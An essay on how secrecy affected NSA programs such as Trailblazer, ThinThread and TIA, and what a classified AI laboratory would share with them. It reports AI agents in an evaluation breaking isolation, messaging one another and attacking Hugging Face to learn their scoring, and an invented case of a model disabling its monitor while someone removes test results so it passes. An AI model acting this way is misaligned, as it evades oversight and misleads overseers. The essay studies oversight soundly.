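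The move was partly public. By early 2004, officials had said that some of Poindexter's projects had gone to intelligence offices, according to an Associated Press report quoted in *Total Information Awareness, Disguised And Alive*, a Slashdot post by unassimilatible. Congress had also left alone a separate $64 million ARDA program that employed some of the same researchers. The ban covered any successor to TIA in any part of the government, but the classified annex allowed some of the work to continue, so only someone who had read the annex could tell whether Basketball was legal.

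The privacy work seems to have ended with the move. *"TIA," NSA* (2006), a post on Military.com, summarizes a later article by Harris, who found that ARDA had dropped the multimillion-dollar research on privacy protection and the effort to build audit trails, which record who looks at which data. The rest of the research kept many of its aims and some of its contractors, but far fewer people could see it. ThinThread's developers say NSA managers had left out their privacy software in much the same way.

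Secrecy may not be the whole reason ARDA dropped the privacy research. Congress had restricted the surviving tools to foreign targets, so ARDA's managers could have decided that software to protect Americans' privacy was no longer worth the money. Harris's documents also did not show that the NSA used TIA's tools in its warrantless surveillance. But if DARPA had dropped its privacy research in the summer of 2003, senators would have demanded an explanation within days.

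### Requirements, contractors and managers

People who blame secrecy for Trailblazer usually have several failings in mind, and secrecy contributed more to some than to others. It had the least to do with the program's shifting requirements. For the Baltimore Sun's *Report criticizes project's oversight*, Siobhan Gorman interviewed 25 intelligence professionals, 13 of whom had worked on Trailblazer or overseen it. Former officials told her that the original plan had more than 1,000 priority items, and that the program passed through three NSA divisions with different priorities. Experts told her that by January 2006 the program had produced a few isolated tools and enough schematic drawings to cover most of a wall.

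Secrecy was probably irrelevant to how Trailblazer's requirements went wrong, since an agency can write a list of 1,000 priorities without it. The FBI's Virtual Case File was unclassified, yet the Justice Department's inspector general publicly blamed its failure partly on poorly defined and slowly changing requirements. Secrecy did keep away outside engineers who might have told the NSA that it was asking for too much, but some of the NSA's own engineers were telling it to build something smaller.

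Secrecy may have made the NSA's reliance on SAIC somewhat worse. Industry and agency experts told the Sun that the company had not supplied enough people with the right skills and had not objected when the NSA made unrealistic demands. Replacing a lead contractor takes longer when the new engineers need clearances. But seven teams had bid for the early design work, so the NSA had a choice of companies. SAIC was also the contractor for Virtual Case File, and clearances do not explain that failure.

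SAIC also had less reason to worry about its reputation. When a company does badly on a public contract, its other customers can read about it. Trailblazer's problems got little press until 2005, and SAIC then referred all questions to the NSA, which had no response. This silence was also unfair to SAIC if the company had a good answer to the criticism.

Weak management is the most ordinary explanation. The NSA's inspector general found "inadequate management and oversight" of contractors, and the Sun's sources said that Trailblazer's overseers lacked the influence or the time to set clear goals. TIA, a public program, had similar trouble. The department approved it without requiring advice from its own experts on privacy, policy and law, and the three contracts for its architecture included no privacy requirements.

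The department corrected some of this within months, after people outside the program complained. It created a board to provide the missing internal oversight and put the acquisition chief in charge. By contrast, Trailblazer's managers were still assembling an independent review team more than three years after the first critical study. Secrecy did not cause the poor management of either program, but it probably helped Trailblazer's managers put off fixing it.

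Secrecy may also have contributed indirectly, by making the NSA badly managed long before Trailblazer. Hayden believed that the agency's isolation had kept out fresh ideas, and the reviewers of the 2000 outage found little accountability. An organization may well become complacent when nobody can compare it with its competitors. This explanation is plausible, but the FBI and many other agencies have managed computer projects badly with less secrecy.

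### ThinThread and its defenders

Secrecy mattered more when the NSA rejected ThinThread, but it was not the original cause there either. A timeline kept by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, quotes a Baltimore Sun article in which intelligence officials blamed the rejection on infighting and the White House's expansion of surveillance powers after September 11. The expansion can't explain why the NSA decided to end development, because it made that decision in August 2001, before the attacks. It might explain why managers later used parts of ThinThread without its privacy protections. Infighting fits the dates better, and it is common in any large organization, secret or not.

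Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a critic of Hayden, has a fuller copy of the audit and makes a stronger claim. He writes that the auditors agreed in their executive summary that ThinThread was the better solution and should be deployed, and that they found NSA managers had deliberately excluded it as an alternative. If he is right, the managers did more than make an honest technical mistake. Even then, the auditors' view that ThinThread was better would be a judgment about a prototype.

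A team that loses a dispute at an ordinary company can sometimes publish its results or persuade a competitor to try its design. ThinThread's developers could do neither. If the decision against them was a bad one, secrecy made it harder to reverse.

Punishing dissent is different because classification gave the government an extra way to do it. Managers in any organization can ignore critics or ruin their careers, but the government also charged Thomas Drake under the Espionage Act. An official who took home papers about a late road project would not normally face such charges. Without classified documents, the case against Drake would have been far weaker and perhaps impossible to bring.

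The searches and the prosecution cannot have caused Trailblazer's failure, because they came after the NSA had abandoned it. Hayden's memorandum of April 2000 and the witnesses' fear of reprisal could have contributed, but nobody knows how many people kept quiet, so nobody can judge how much damage the fear did.

TIA's critics had much less to fear, because most of them did not work for DARPA and needed nothing from it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain DARPA messages about getting personal information from the data broker Acxiom. A senior Acxiom official had suggested ways to avoid public scrutiny of the data transfers. People connected with the public program also wanted to hide parts of it, but a small advocacy group found out.

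### What the overseers could find out

Secrecy most clearly affects overseers, who depend largely on a secret agency to tell them what it is doing. Senator Ron Wyden, who had led the effort to close TIA, sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. At an open hearing in February 2006, he asked whether several of Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence agencies. John Negroponte, the director of national intelligence, and Robert Mueller, the head of the FBI, said they did not know. Hayden, by then Negroponte's deputy, replied, "I'd like to answer in closed session."

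Hayden may have had no lawful alternative. Wyden may have got a full answer later that day, but he could not have repeated it to the voters who had supported him. More than two years after Congress ended TIA, Wyden, one of its chief opponents, was still asking whether the work had stopped.

Eddington says something similar happened with ThinThread. He reads the audit as showing that Hayden resisted information requests from Diane Roark and then from the whole House intelligence committee, and the Cato Institute article gives page numbers for this. NSA managers, however, maintained that the agency had been responsive to Congress.

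However, a lack of information does not fully explain what Congress did. The 2001 study gave the House committee enough information to justify a pause before the NSA hired SAIC, but members faced little outside pressure to act on it. Legislators heard about TIA from voters, newspapers and advocacy groups across the political spectrum, while a member who let Trailblazer continue would hear from almost nobody.

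### The case against blaming secrecy

Unclassified projects fail in the same ways. The GAO published criticism of the Federal Aviation Administration's new air traffic control system for years, but the agency still spent more than a billion dollars on it before abandoning much of it in 1994. The FBI also had public warnings about its computer modernization. The issue of FAS's *Secrecy News* (2003) that reported the end of TIA carried a headline about the GAO faulting that effort, but the FBI continued with Virtual Case File until 2005.

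These cases make it hard to argue that openness would have saved Trailblazer, but secrecy could still have made the failure more expensive. Suppose agencies start 100 secret projects and 100 public ones, and 40 of each fail, so secrecy has no effect on the failure rate. If overseers stop each failing public project after it has spent $200 million, and each failing secret one after $500 million, secrecy has wasted an extra $12 billion. Nobody has published the real figures, because a fair comparison would need the budgets of programs that are still secret.

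Some secret systems have also worked. The NSA put the Real Time Regional Gateway into service during a war, and it used Accumulo internally before releasing it. An older example is Corona, the first American spy satellite program, which failed about a dozen times before it returned film from orbit in August 1960. The launches were public, but a cover story about science hid the program's purpose. If Congress had debated that purpose after each failure, it might have ended the program too early.

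The successes suggest that secrecy does the most harm when managers have no other way to learn that they are failing. Soldiers who used the Gateway could complain about it, and the managers of a satellite program could see whether film came back. Trailblazer was years away from operating, so it had few users who could say whether it worked. The NSA could have reduced this danger, without telling the public anything, by giving analysts a small version early.

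These cases are also not a random sample of secret programs. Trailblazer is famous because it failed and people were angry enough to talk about it. Suppose half of 100 secret programs fail, and reporters hear about half of the failures but only one in ten of the successes. The public then knows about 25 failures and 5 successes, and might conclude that five in six secret programs fail. The public could also underestimate the failure rate, because agencies have good reason to boast about successes and keep failures quiet.

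TIA was also unusual because it had a frightening name and a notorious manager, and it drew attention from three senators, which most public research programs never do. An open program can receive as little scrutiny as a secret one if nobody finds it interesting. Trailblazer's problems were mostly with contracts and software, and they might have bored the public even if every document had been available.

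Nobody can show that ThinThread would have worked on a large scale. If it would have failed, the NSA lost very little by rejecting it, and much of the case against secrecy is weaker. The developers' supporters can partly answer this by saying that the agency could have tested ThinThread at several more sites for a small fraction of what it paid SAIC. A failed test would have ended the argument in 2001 or 2002. It is fair to criticize the managers for not running one, whether or not the system was any good.

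### Delay

These objections refute the claim that secrecy caused Trailblazer to fail. The program had unclear goals and weak managers, and it would probably have been in trouble in any organization. It is more plausible that secrecy delayed the correction of its problems. The 2001 study shows that secrecy did not greatly delay their discovery by insiders, but for several years the people who knew about them could not tell anyone who was able to force a change.

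The press covered Trailblazer late. Gorman's long articles on it appeared in January 2006, and the NSA abandoned the program that year. The agency was probably changing course regardless of her articles, because it had a new director and had already begun work on Turbulence.

Some of the delay also came from a choice that secrecy did not require. The intelligence committees could have asked the GAO to examine Trailblazer without publishing anything, but they habitually did not ask. That habit kept independent auditors away from the program as much as the classification rules did.

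It is impossible to say how much time secrecy added. TIA lost its funding about ten months after the public became alarmed, but it faced a simpler complaint and had spent far less money than Trailblazer. Public criticism of the FBI and air traffic projects took much longer to have any effect. Even the narrower claim would be weaker if the 2001 study's redacted recommendations favored repairing Trailblazer, because the committee may then have been patient only because it was following expert advice.

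## What a classified AI laboratory would share with the NSA

As of December 2026, the US government has not announced a classified laboratory for frontier AI. Several people have proposed a government project, though they differ over how it should work and how secret it would be. The most official proposal came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. MeriTalk reported that the commission's top recommendation was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental work.

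The commission wanted the Pentagon to give the project high priority for scarce supplies, and it wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI and cloud companies. It did not say the work should be classified. But the original Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from most of Congress, so the comparison suggests a good deal of secrecy. Axios (2025) noted that both parties were keen to outcompete China and that neither Congress nor the administration intended to regulate the industry much.

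Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had described a government project in more detail that June in his essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the government would be running some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could handle superintelligence. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the leading companies would work with the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. The project would need strict secrecy, since one of its main purposes would be to stop China from stealing the models and the methods behind them.

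Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, is more doubtful. Its paper *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds it very unclear whether one project would be better than several, and tentatively concludes that a single project would probably be worse because it would concentrate power. A government could reduce that danger by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or by publishing more about the risks. But the project's leaders could later abandon such policies, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling its products to survive.

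Forethought has also considered a project shared among governments in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which it calls unfinished and does not plan to continue. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English. Partner governments would probably insist on inspecting the work they were funding, so the project would get some scrutiny from people outside any one agency, even if it hid its models from everyone else.

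Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang opposed an AGI Manhattan Project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They thought China would notice an American attempt to dominate the technology and try to stop it, perhaps by sabotage. That November, the Trump administration compared its Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but that program connects the Energy Department's computers and scientific data for research and isn't a secret effort to build AGI.

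### What the government has set up

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force," a task force named with his preferred term for advanced AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Clayton would lead it and that it would consult AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says that it will not function as a research laboratory, and Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* notes that the administration isn't presenting it as a conventional regulator. It has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the government's role, which would make the report due in early February 2027.

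The Super Intelligence Force's charter includes a review of how the government learns about AI breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff, so an intelligence chief has a large say in what the government does next, though he could recommend more openness as easily as less.

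The Justice Department has created a task force to work with Clayton's. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its job as coordinating AI cases and countering misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that prosecutors should notify it, when it asks, at the start of an AI-related investigation and again before filing charges. If the department began treating leaks from AI companies as a national security matter, the task force would learn of those cases early.

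The government might also have an unannounced laboratory, but it would be hard to hire hundreds of well-known researchers and equip a huge data center without anybody noticing. Even the NSA issued press releases about Trailblazer.

### How the NSA gets its AI models

At least some of the NSA's most advanced AI comes from Anthropic, which the NSA's parent, the Defense Department, has blacklisted. Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic claimed in June 2024 to be the first company to put frontier models on classified government networks. In July 2025, Anthropic and three other AI companies signed Defense Department contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic then refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, Trump told federal agencies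 to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk.

The Pentagon had made itself dependent on Anthropic, the company it was now excluding. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that until recently Anthropic had provided the only AI system able to run in the Pentagon's classified cloud.

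In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview anyway. Anthropic had limited the model to around 40 organizations, only 12 of which it named, because it was so good at finding software flaws. The Decoder relayed a New York Times report that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had personally approved the arrangement. Intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run other companies' current models on their classified networks, but Mythos could run on older chips. According to The Next Web, the White House also approved a secret request for $9 billion to relieve the shortage.

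TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic also had half a dozen engineers working inside the NSA, adapting Mythos to the agency's needs. The Financial Times said the NSA was using the model for offensive hacking, but it was unclear whether the engineers helped with live operations. The agency would neither confirm nor deny the report.

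The supply proved unreliable in June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In response, the company switched both off for every customer. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that some NSA analysts lost a tool they had been using, although the agency might still have had earlier versions. The department lifted the order on June 30, after 18 days.

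An appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in September by two votes to one, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing. But Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that other agencies can buy Claude at a 40 percent discount under a government-wide deal.

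George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) offered journalists an interview with Jessica Tillipman, who studies government contracts, about how these contracts increasingly set the rules for military AI in place of laws. The NSA's deal seems to be an example. The Decoder reported that the draft contract barred the model from processing Americans' data, a clause the public knows about only because somebody told a newspaper. This is a stronger promise than ThinThread's encryption, but it may not last any longer, because the two parties can renegotiate the contract in private.

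### What would carry over

A classified laboratory would have a small pool of people to hire from. Clearances normally require US citizenship, but many of the leading AI researchers at American institutions come from abroad. The laboratory would also be trying to hire the people qualified to review its work, because an evaluator needs both a clearance and recent experience with frontier models. Most people with that experience would have worked for the laboratory or one of its contractors, or would hope to. The NSA had this problem when managers and executives kept moving between the agency and SAIC.

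Overseers would depend heavily on tests that the laboratory itself designed and ran. A legislator can't judge a model by reading about it, and a good score may mean only that the testers asked easy questions. A briefing can also be misunderstood. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Defense One reports that an unnamed US official then told The Economist's defense editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was part of an authorized exercise to find weaknesses in internal networks. The official may well have been right, but Warner had no published results to cite, and outsiders had none to check either account against.

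Complaints and the evidence for them would also be classified, so an employee who thought a test was misleading could not consult a university laboratory that ran similar tests.

The laboratory would probably rely on contractors even more than Trailblazer did, though in a different way. The NSA hired SAIC to build a new system, whereas Anthropic already owned Mythos and could refuse certain uses. A government laboratory could end that kind of dependence by owning its models. But the commission's plan would pay existing companies to do much of the work, and Aschenbrenner expected the companies' researchers to staff the project, so the people who knew enough to criticize a contractor's model would often be the ones who had built it.

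Finally, the people in charge could shut down an alternative simply by deciding to, as NSA managers did with ThinThread in August 2001. If the government merged the leading companies into one laboratory, it would eliminate alternatives on a far larger scale. Forethought argues that a single project would leave fewer people with both the skill to expose malpractice and a reason to do so. Teams could still compete inside the laboratory, but a manager who controlled their budgets could end the competition.

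### An engineer and an altered test

An invented case shows how these conditions could work together. Maya is an engineer at a classified laboratory. One of the laboratory's safety tests gives a model 400 simulated jobs and counts how many times it tries to switch off the software that monitors it. The model does so in 24 jobs, or 6 percent, which is above the limit of 2 percent. A week later, Maya notices that someone has removed 60 jobs as faulty, including 20 of those 24. The official result is now 4 out of 340, or about 1.2 percent, so the model passes.

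Somebody may have removed the jobs for an honest reason, since tests often contain faulty questions. But the model misbehaved in a third of the removed jobs and in about one in 85 of those that remain, so that explanation needs checking.

She can tell her manager first. If her manager made the change, she can go to an inspector general, or to the intelligence committees if the laboratory belongs to an intelligence agency. Her complaint would be strong if officials had used the altered figure to mislead Congress. If they say two groups of engineers disagree about which jobs are faulty, she would find it harder to show that this is the kind of serious problem the 1998 whistleblower law covers.

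An investigator needs the original 400 jobs, the record of who removed which ones, and the same version of the model. An inspector general could demand all of this but might have nobody able to interpret it. A cleared outside evaluator could rerun the test. If each job takes half an hour, 20 machines can run all 400 in ten hours. Reading the 60 disputed jobs might take a few people another week.

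Trailblazer's critics had to wait much longer:

| What happened | Time after the hotline complaint |
|---|---|
| The auditors began work | 7 months |
| The NSA received a draft | 21 months |
| The auditors issued the final report | 27 months |
| The NSA told them it had postponed Milestone B | 29 months |
| The public saw a redacted copy | 8 years and 9 months |

Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Mythos 5 in June. At a similar pace, Maya's laboratory could replace the model before an investigation as slow as Trailblazer's had begun, and her managers could say that the complaint was out of date. Under the 1998 law, her complaint should reach Congress within about three weeks, but the law doesn't require anyone to rerun the test.

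Maya's problem is simpler than the ThinThread team's. She is asking whether somebody changed a result improperly, which a file of removed jobs might settle. Binney and his colleagues were asking the NSA to choose a different design, and no single document could prove that they were right.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Trailblazer's auditors could not test the finished system because it didn't exist. Evaluators can question a trained AI model and get answers the same day, and every copy of a given version is identical. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models from several companies in this way. In its December 2025 report, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the institute said it had found "vulnerabilities in every system [it] tested", even though safeguards were improving.

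Such a test is fast but not conclusive, because a model may behave better when it detects a test, and evaluators can only test for dangers they have thought of. They also need the version the laboratory actually uses, including any connected tools. Still, outsiders could find a serious fault in a model in less time than Trailblazer's auditors took to start work.

Overseers could also compare a government model with private companies' models. If the secret model did worse on a standard test than one that anybody could buy, legislators wouldn't need to understand the engineering to ask why. Trailblazer had no commercial equivalent. This comparison would be possible only while the government left capable competitors outside the project, and only for abilities that companies let others test.

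The NSA's history is also less useful here because Trailblazer wasted money by failing to work, while an AI system could be dangerous because it works very well. A model might write excellent code and also break into computers that its operators never told it to touch. User satisfaction helped the Real Time Regional Gateway succeed, but it wouldn't guarantee that such a model was safe, because the model's users would be happy with it until the break-in. Stellar Wind is a better NSA precedent, because the technology was useful and its developers complained that managers had removed the protections.

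### The case for secrecy

The strongest reason for secrecy is the risk of theft. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and the owner can't make them secret again. Someone who steals a powerful hacking model could also use it immediately, as Anthropic recognized when it restricted Mythos Preview. A laboratory therefore has good reason to hide its weights, its most valuable methods and the details of any attack that its models discover.

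A government project could probably afford better protection than any single company, and it would have fewer separate security systems to guard. But Forethought notes that it would attract more determined attacks, and that a very large project might have more people and buildings to protect than several small ones. Snowden's leak shows that government secrecy can fail too. The government could instead require private companies to meet high security standards.

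Secrecy could reduce the pressure to race, because a laboratory with no customers has no reason to rush out a product ahead of competitors. A single project would also end most racing between Western companies. But teams inside it might still compete, and China might respond by speeding up. If the government justified the project by the need to beat China, the project's leaders would find it hard to stop and repair an unsafe model, as the commission's call for "racing to" AGI suggests.

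A laboratory could get much of this protection without hiding its failures. A foreign government gains far less from learning that an American model failed a safety test than from stealing the model's weights. Test results can sometimes reveal a weakness that an attacker could use, so the laboratory would have to leave out some details, but it could usually still publish how many tests the model failed.

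### What private laboratories hide

A private laboratory can also share several of the NSA's problems without classifying anything. Private laboratories keep their weights and methods secret, and they use models internally before the public can see them. They can also make employees afraid to speak. Until OpenAI dropped the practice in 2024, its departing staff risked losing valuable shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company.

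A classified AI laboratory would differ from a commercial one mainly in how many outsiders could find out about a failure. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face was free to disclose the attack, and did so on July 16, three days after it ended. OpenAI worked out only on July 20 that its own agents had probably done it.

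On August 26, about six weeks after the attack, OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood, published reports on it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, and METR judged that they did so mainly to learn how the evaluation scored their work. These reports came out much faster than the Trailblazer audit, though METR was reconstructing one incident and the auditors had to examine a whole program.

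The outside groups still needed OpenAI to give them access, and a company could refuse more easily if no victim were publicly known. If the laboratory had been classified, Hugging Face might have announced the attack without learning who was responsible. The government could then have classified the laboratory's part in it, and an outside group would have needed clearances to investigate.

Some companies have promised more regular access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the company committed to letting third-party evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said OpenAI would do the same. The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed later that month also calls for outside auditors, but the Associated Press described it as a way for the companies to police themselves. All these arrangements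 are voluntary, and an evaluator whom a company can dismiss is in much the same position as the NSA's inspector general was during Trailblazer.

Private employees have some legal protection that Maya might lack. A California law in force since January 2026 covers staff at frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. Their employers can't punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable manager. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous way to report inside the company. The law doesn't protect disclosures to the press, and its special protections exclude many engineers because of the jobs they do, although California's general whistleblower law may cover them. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI employees nationwide.

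An employee of a federal laboratory could not count on California's law, because a state has little power over the federal government. Even a contractor's employee in San Francisco could not lawfully give classified test results to a state official who had no authority to see them. Moving a private laboratory into a classified program could therefore immediately take away some of its employees' options, unless Congress provided substitutes.

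### What might have worked for Trailblazer

Independent evaluators with security clearances would have helped most in the dispute over ThinThread. They could have run ThinThread and an early part of Trailblazer on the same recorded traffic, with a pass mark both sides had accepted beforehand. The results would also have given Congress a way to answer the NSA's claim that the world's best experts supported its approach.

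An AI laboratory's evaluators would need their own computers and the right to see discarded tests as well as final scores. Congress should pay them, so that the laboratory can't cut their budget after a bad result. They would still tend to become insiders, because they would work with the same people for years and might want jobs at the laboratory. Replacing some of the team every year or two would reduce this problem, but people would leave just as they had learned how the laboratory worked.

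The evaluators' judgment must also lead to a timely decision, which Milestone B failed to ensure. Congress could let the money for further training run out on a fixed date unless the evaluators had reported. Delay would then hurt the managers more than their critics. But a rigid deadline could stop a good project because an evaluator fell ill or a computer broke, so someone outside the laboratory would need the power to grant a short extension.

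If the NSA had kept competing teams, it would still have had ThinThread available, probably at a modest cost, until Trailblazer was shown to work. Only an official above both teams should have been able to end either one, and only after both had taken the same test.

Developing two competing designs is harder with frontier AI, because training a second model can cost nearly as much as training the first and the two teams might race each other. It would be cheaper to pay a second team to attack the first team's model and reward it for the faults it finds. That team would catch many dangers, but it could not show that there was a safer way to build the model, as a second design might.

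Protected access to Congress would have countered Hayden's memorandum of April 2000 by making it less frightening for NSA staff to contradict their director. Employees would need a way to speak to the committees without first telling the agency, and a right to challenge reprisals in court. These protections would have helped Drake while he was talking to investigators, but not after he went to a reporter. A complaint can also be wrong or malicious, so managers should get a chance to reply before Congress acts on it.

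Access alone would not have been enough, since Trailblazer continued long after the House committee had read its own study criticizing the program. The committees would also have needed their own cleared engineers, or a standing request to the GAO to examine any program above a certain cost. Legislators would then have had someone to ask when an agency said its critics didn't understand the technology.

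Timed declassification would have shortened the long silence after each review. If Congress had published even a one-page summary of the July 2001 study six months later, in January 2002, it would have come out about eight months before the NSA hired SAIC. Other legislators and outside engineers could have asked why the agency was about to sign a large contract despite the criticism. The NSA's managers should not have had the final say on what to remove from the summary.

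An AI laboratory could publish the pass marks for its tests in advance, then report the number of failed tests and serious incidents within six months. It could keep the weights and the details of attacks secret for much longer. Companies replace their models so quickly that the report might come too late to stop a dangerous one. But unlike the Trailblazer audit, it would reach the public while the same managers were probably still in charge.
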